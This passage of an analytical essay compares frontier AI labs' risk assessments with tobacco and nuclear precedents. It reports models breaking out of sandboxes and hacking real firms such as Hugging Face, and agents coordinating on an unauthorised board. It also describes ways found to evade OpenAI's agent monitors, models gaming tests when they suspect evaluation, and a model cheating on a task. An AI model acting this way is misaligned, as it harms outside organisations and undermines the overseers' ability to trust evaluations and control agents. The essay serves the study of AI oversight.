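In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. In one test, described in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. The model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

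This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 of its tests but suspects a test in 960 of them. If we count all 1,000, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%, but if we trust only the 40 in which it didn't suspect a test, the rate could be as high as about 7%.

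A low rating for one model is compatible with Hubinger's much higher estimate for the decade. If labs released 20 models in ten years and each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be nearly 10%:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Later models may also be more dangerous than today's. And we can't calculate the ratio of an outside expert's estimate to an insider's "low", because "low" is not a probability.

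### Outside reviews

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test. This supports Anthropic's own warning about the limits of its tests and makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the low rating is wrong.

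In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Internal use can create risks before the public has access to a model. The companies gave METR more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had received before.

METR was particularly concerned about rogue deployments, in which AI agents operate without the company's permission. It expected a substantial increase within months in how robust such a deployment could plausibly be. A company's risk rating can therefore quickly become outdated, even if it was right at first. METR recommended regular outside assessments across the industry and tentatively planned another for late 2026.

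Other reviews grade the companies' practices. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind remained the top three companies. The grades covered areas including risk assessment, safety frameworks and preparation for existential risks. A high grade is evidence that a company has a better process than the others, but it is not an independent judgment of whether a particular model is safe.

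### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Marks later wrote that models from more than one developer had recently escaped test environments and hacked real companies, "even though no one asked them to do this".

OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

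When many agents are involved, it isn't enough to judge them one at a time. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking another company when it works alone. Among 1,200 properly isolated agents, we would expect about one attacker. But if the agents can share ideas and build on each other's work, their decisions are no longer independent, and hundreds may join the same attack. An assessment that assumed isolation would miss this risk even if its estimate for a single agent was correct, much as a fallout forecast would be wrong if it left out the stratosphere.

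The failure of the isolation shows that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but to judge how wrong its staff's forecasts were, we would need to know what probability they gave such an attack beforehand. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 was probably far too low, but anyone who said 1 in 5 may have judged the risk well and accepted it anyway. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

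*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), another METR review, gives a better idea of what OpenAI had overlooked. With OpenAI's cooperation, two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI was using on 21 July to watch its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

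After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, according to Nolan. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

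## Where the AI case resembles the precedents and where it differs

Three of the six mechanisms found in the older cases have clearly operated at frontier AI labs. Labs have overlooked routes to harm, justified their work by pointing to a worse competitor and lost staff who objected. The evidence on the other three is disputed, missing or contrary.

### Withholding and the standard of proof

Nobody has yet shown that an AI lab hid its scientists' private judgments, but California alleges something close to that in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while breaking its own policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the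 attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Two years earlier, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had accused the labs of hiding dangers, as Burga reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (2024).

The complaint gives only the state's allegations, and OpenAI replied that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The complaint mainly contrasts what OpenAI said with what it did. To show that OpenAI withheld information as tobacco companies did, the state would need documents in which OpenAI's scientists judged the test environment unsafe while the company was vouching for it.

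Some opponents of AI regulation demand strong proof of danger. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) compares them with the cigarette companies and quotes S. J. Green, who led research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s. Green later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

This mechanism is largely absent from the risk assessments that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes claims that the company must defend, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The next month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as low instead of very low, because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Anthropic thus treated uncertainty as a reason to raise its risk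 estimate, whereas cigarette companies had used it to dismiss a danger. However, Anthropic sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and updated two of them before the August report, so it could loosen a threshold as its models approached it.

### Omitted pathways and stacked assumptions

Labs have clearly omitted pathways to harm, including the safety test itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

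Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of model sessions. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute overlooked a similar danger, so independence from the company did not prevent the mistake. When the institute tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, it deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

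We don't know whether labs stack favourable assumptions, because they mostly describe risks in words rather than numbers. In its August report, Anthropic called it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they were misaligned in this way, it thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One reader might take this to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail, which gives a combined risk of 0.3%. Another might take it to mean 10% and 40%, which gives 4%, about 13 times as high.

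Several of Anthropic's arguments could also fail together. The company supports its claim with experience of earlier models and tests of the current ones. Both kinds of evidence become weaker if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which it lists as a possible limitation.

### The worse competitor

AI labs most resemble the Manhattan Project in arguing that somebody worse would otherwise build the technology first. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay published online with a book that argues against building superhuman AI, gives several examples. Elon Musk, who had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he started an AI company after realising that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Researchers at AI companies have told worried parents that China would build the technology first if the researchers stopped.

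The essay's first objection is that OpenAI's founders did not give China as their reason for starting it. Its second is that anyone who truly feared both outcomes would at least propose an international treaty. The second objection is somewhat weaker now that lab employees have signed the July 2026 statement in favour of tools for slowing AI development.

Even if the competitor really is worse, joining the race reduces the total risk only under this condition:

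increase in the chance that the safer lab leads × (competitor's risk − safer lab's risk) > risk added by extra competition

Suppose a competitor's AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a safer lab's AI would have a 10% chance. If the safer lab enters the race and has a 30% chance of leading it, the total risk falls from 20% to 17%. But if the extra competition makes every lab hurry and adds 5 percentage points, the total becomes 22%, which is higher than if the safer lab had stayed out. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and each lab has an interest in believing that it is the safer one.

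Germany's surrender in 1945 gave the physicists building the atomic bomb a natural moment to reconsider. AI researchers may never get one, because each lab has several competitors, and they can all cite one another as a reason to continue.

### Losing dissenters

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three say the company punished them for being outspoken, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so the company also lost a link to outside experts.

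Whoever is right about the firings, many worried people have stayed. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement. In late November, *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧* (郑, 2026), a Chinese-language article citing Axios, reported that some people inside OpenAI and Anthropic had proposed keeping unreleased models in-house or even pausing training.

It is less clear whether a few people at the labs keep knowledge from their colleagues, as happened at Philip Morris. According to the California complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. If that is true, nobody at the company knew about the attack before then, so a few people could not have been keeping it from the rest.

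### Why lab leaders warn about their own products

AI companies differ most from tobacco companies in what they say publicly about the risks of their products. In 2000, Philip Morris told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its website was not an admission that cigarettes cause illness. Anthropic told the same agency in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). OpenAI wrote in September that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

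Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words on risk, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing. But companies list risks partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. A long list is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company's leaders think each risk is.

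Critics suspect that the warnings are a strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decision-making. In early 2023, politicians were concerned with discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Kayser-Bril argues that executives drew attention to extinction to make these problems look small and to present themselves as the only people able to control AI. In March 2023, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed observed it. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction warning and praising voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the Act.

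Matias draws a similar lesson from Cold War physicists and suggests that some prominent people who warn about AI may want the lasting influence and funding that weapons experts enjoyed. He acknowledges that independent researchers like himself also have a financial interest, because they want governments to pay for independent testing.

The order of events in 2023 doesn't show that the warnings caused the politicians to change course, and Kayser-Bril offers no internal papers that describe such a plan. The theory also doesn't easily explain earlier warnings. Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence shortly before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, when there was no AI Act to weaken. Warnings can also hurt a company. California's complaint against OpenAI quotes its current and former employees on the danger of losing control to support the case against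 it.

The early date of these statements does not prove they were sincere, however. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that an executive who made such statements in 2015 could gain attention and tens of millions of dollars from funders who took extinction seriously. It also suggests that some leaders accept the arguments without feeling that the disaster could really happen. Recruitment is another possible motive, because a company that talks about danger may find it easier to hire people who want to prevent it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's mission had been "central to our lives".

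These explanations predict different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Leaders are as worried in private messages as in speeches, and accept delays that cost them money |
| Belief without feeling | Leaders give high probabilities in private, but their budgets and schedules ignore them |
| Recruitment | Hiring plans treat the warnings as a way to attract staff |
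| Impressing investors or shaping regulation | Leaders' private estimates are much lower than their public ones, or their lobbyists oppose rules they support in speeches |

If the labs' private estimates of the risk turned out to be much lower than their public ones, the labs would be overstating the risk in public, whereas the tobacco companies understated it. A warning may also be both sincere and good for business.

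A company can also publicize one risk while playing down another. California alleges that OpenAI warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade but misled the public about the safety of its own tests. Similarly, Kayser-Bril reports that in a trial in early 2026, experts from Meta and YouTube said the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, both run frontier AI labs.

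### No accepted theory and no accident record

The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could calculate how fast burning air would gain and lose energy. No equivalent calculation exists for catastrophe from AI, and lab leaders' estimates are very broad. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". A former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence said more than 10% and less than 90%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave 10% to 25% for something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation.

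*Making Sense of the Death Race* contrasts these figures with bridge design, where engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that limit. The essay calls the estimates guesses but argues that they are probably too low, because people who start ambitious projects tend to be optimistic. If so, an insider could sound alarming and still underestimate the risk. But without an accepted theory, the essay's claim that disaster is likely is just as hard to check.

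There is also no good accident record for AI. Lipsitch and Inglesby could calculate an infection rate by dividing four infections by 2,044 laboratory-years. For AI, the rate depends heavily on which tests we count. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, while the British test had 9 in 43 runs, a rate about 10,000 times as high. Much of the difference may be because the British test always allowed internet access, whereas Anthropic's search covered every transcript in which access seemed possible. The two counts also involved different models and different definitions of an incident. Labs release new models every few months, so even a careful record for one model may not apply to the next.

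### Models that recognise a test

An influenza virus spreads between ferrets in the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, but an AI model may behave differently if it suspects a test. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones in recognising tests within a few months.

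A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic examined the models' internal workings during automated audits and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company did not report how much this changed behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

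Small experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured agents' behaviour. If a safety test also reduced misbehaviour fivefold, a measured rate of 3% would mean about 15% in real use. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

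In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description had the opposite effect from a true one. Tests can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer.

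Insiders and outsiders have already disagreed about what such results mean. Anthropic and the UK institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. But they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

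Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the British incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as a failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

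The institute's own forecasts have also been imperfect. In May 2026 it predicted that AI systems would become harder to oversee. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

### How soon outsiders can see inside

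Most tobacco papers from the 1950s stayed private until the 1990s, and Exxon's early climate briefings became widely known only in 2015. Outsiders are learning about AI labs much sooner. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in the following month. By October, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) had described the company's politics using internal Slack messages. But leakers choose which messages to pass on, just as lawyers chose which tobacco memos to publicise.

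Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have also promised to let in auditors. They signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
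| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls, already in force | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The controls address this summer's incidents fairly directly. They are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as the White House put it (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). However, Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, the auditors will also have a stake in keeping them as clients. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, auditors were more likely to approve a client's accounts, even when the client was imaginary.

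Companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time. In September, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it beforehand to the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). METR did test Mythos 5.1, and the institute later tested its successor, Mythos 5.2.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would rather withhold. California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after what the state describes as months of resistance to its subpoenas (legal demands for documents). The state says OpenAI provided mostly public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The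 state's lawyers therefore have good reason to seek records of what staff knew when OpenAI made those claims.

Such an archive would look very different from the tobacco papers. Anthropic's scan alone covered about 24 times as many transcripts as the whole tobacco collection has documents, but transcripts record what models did, not what scientists believed. Staff chat messages and internal risk assessments would be the closest equivalent to the chemists' memos. The lawsuit may make staff write these more guardedly, and a confidentiality order or settlement could still keep them from the public.
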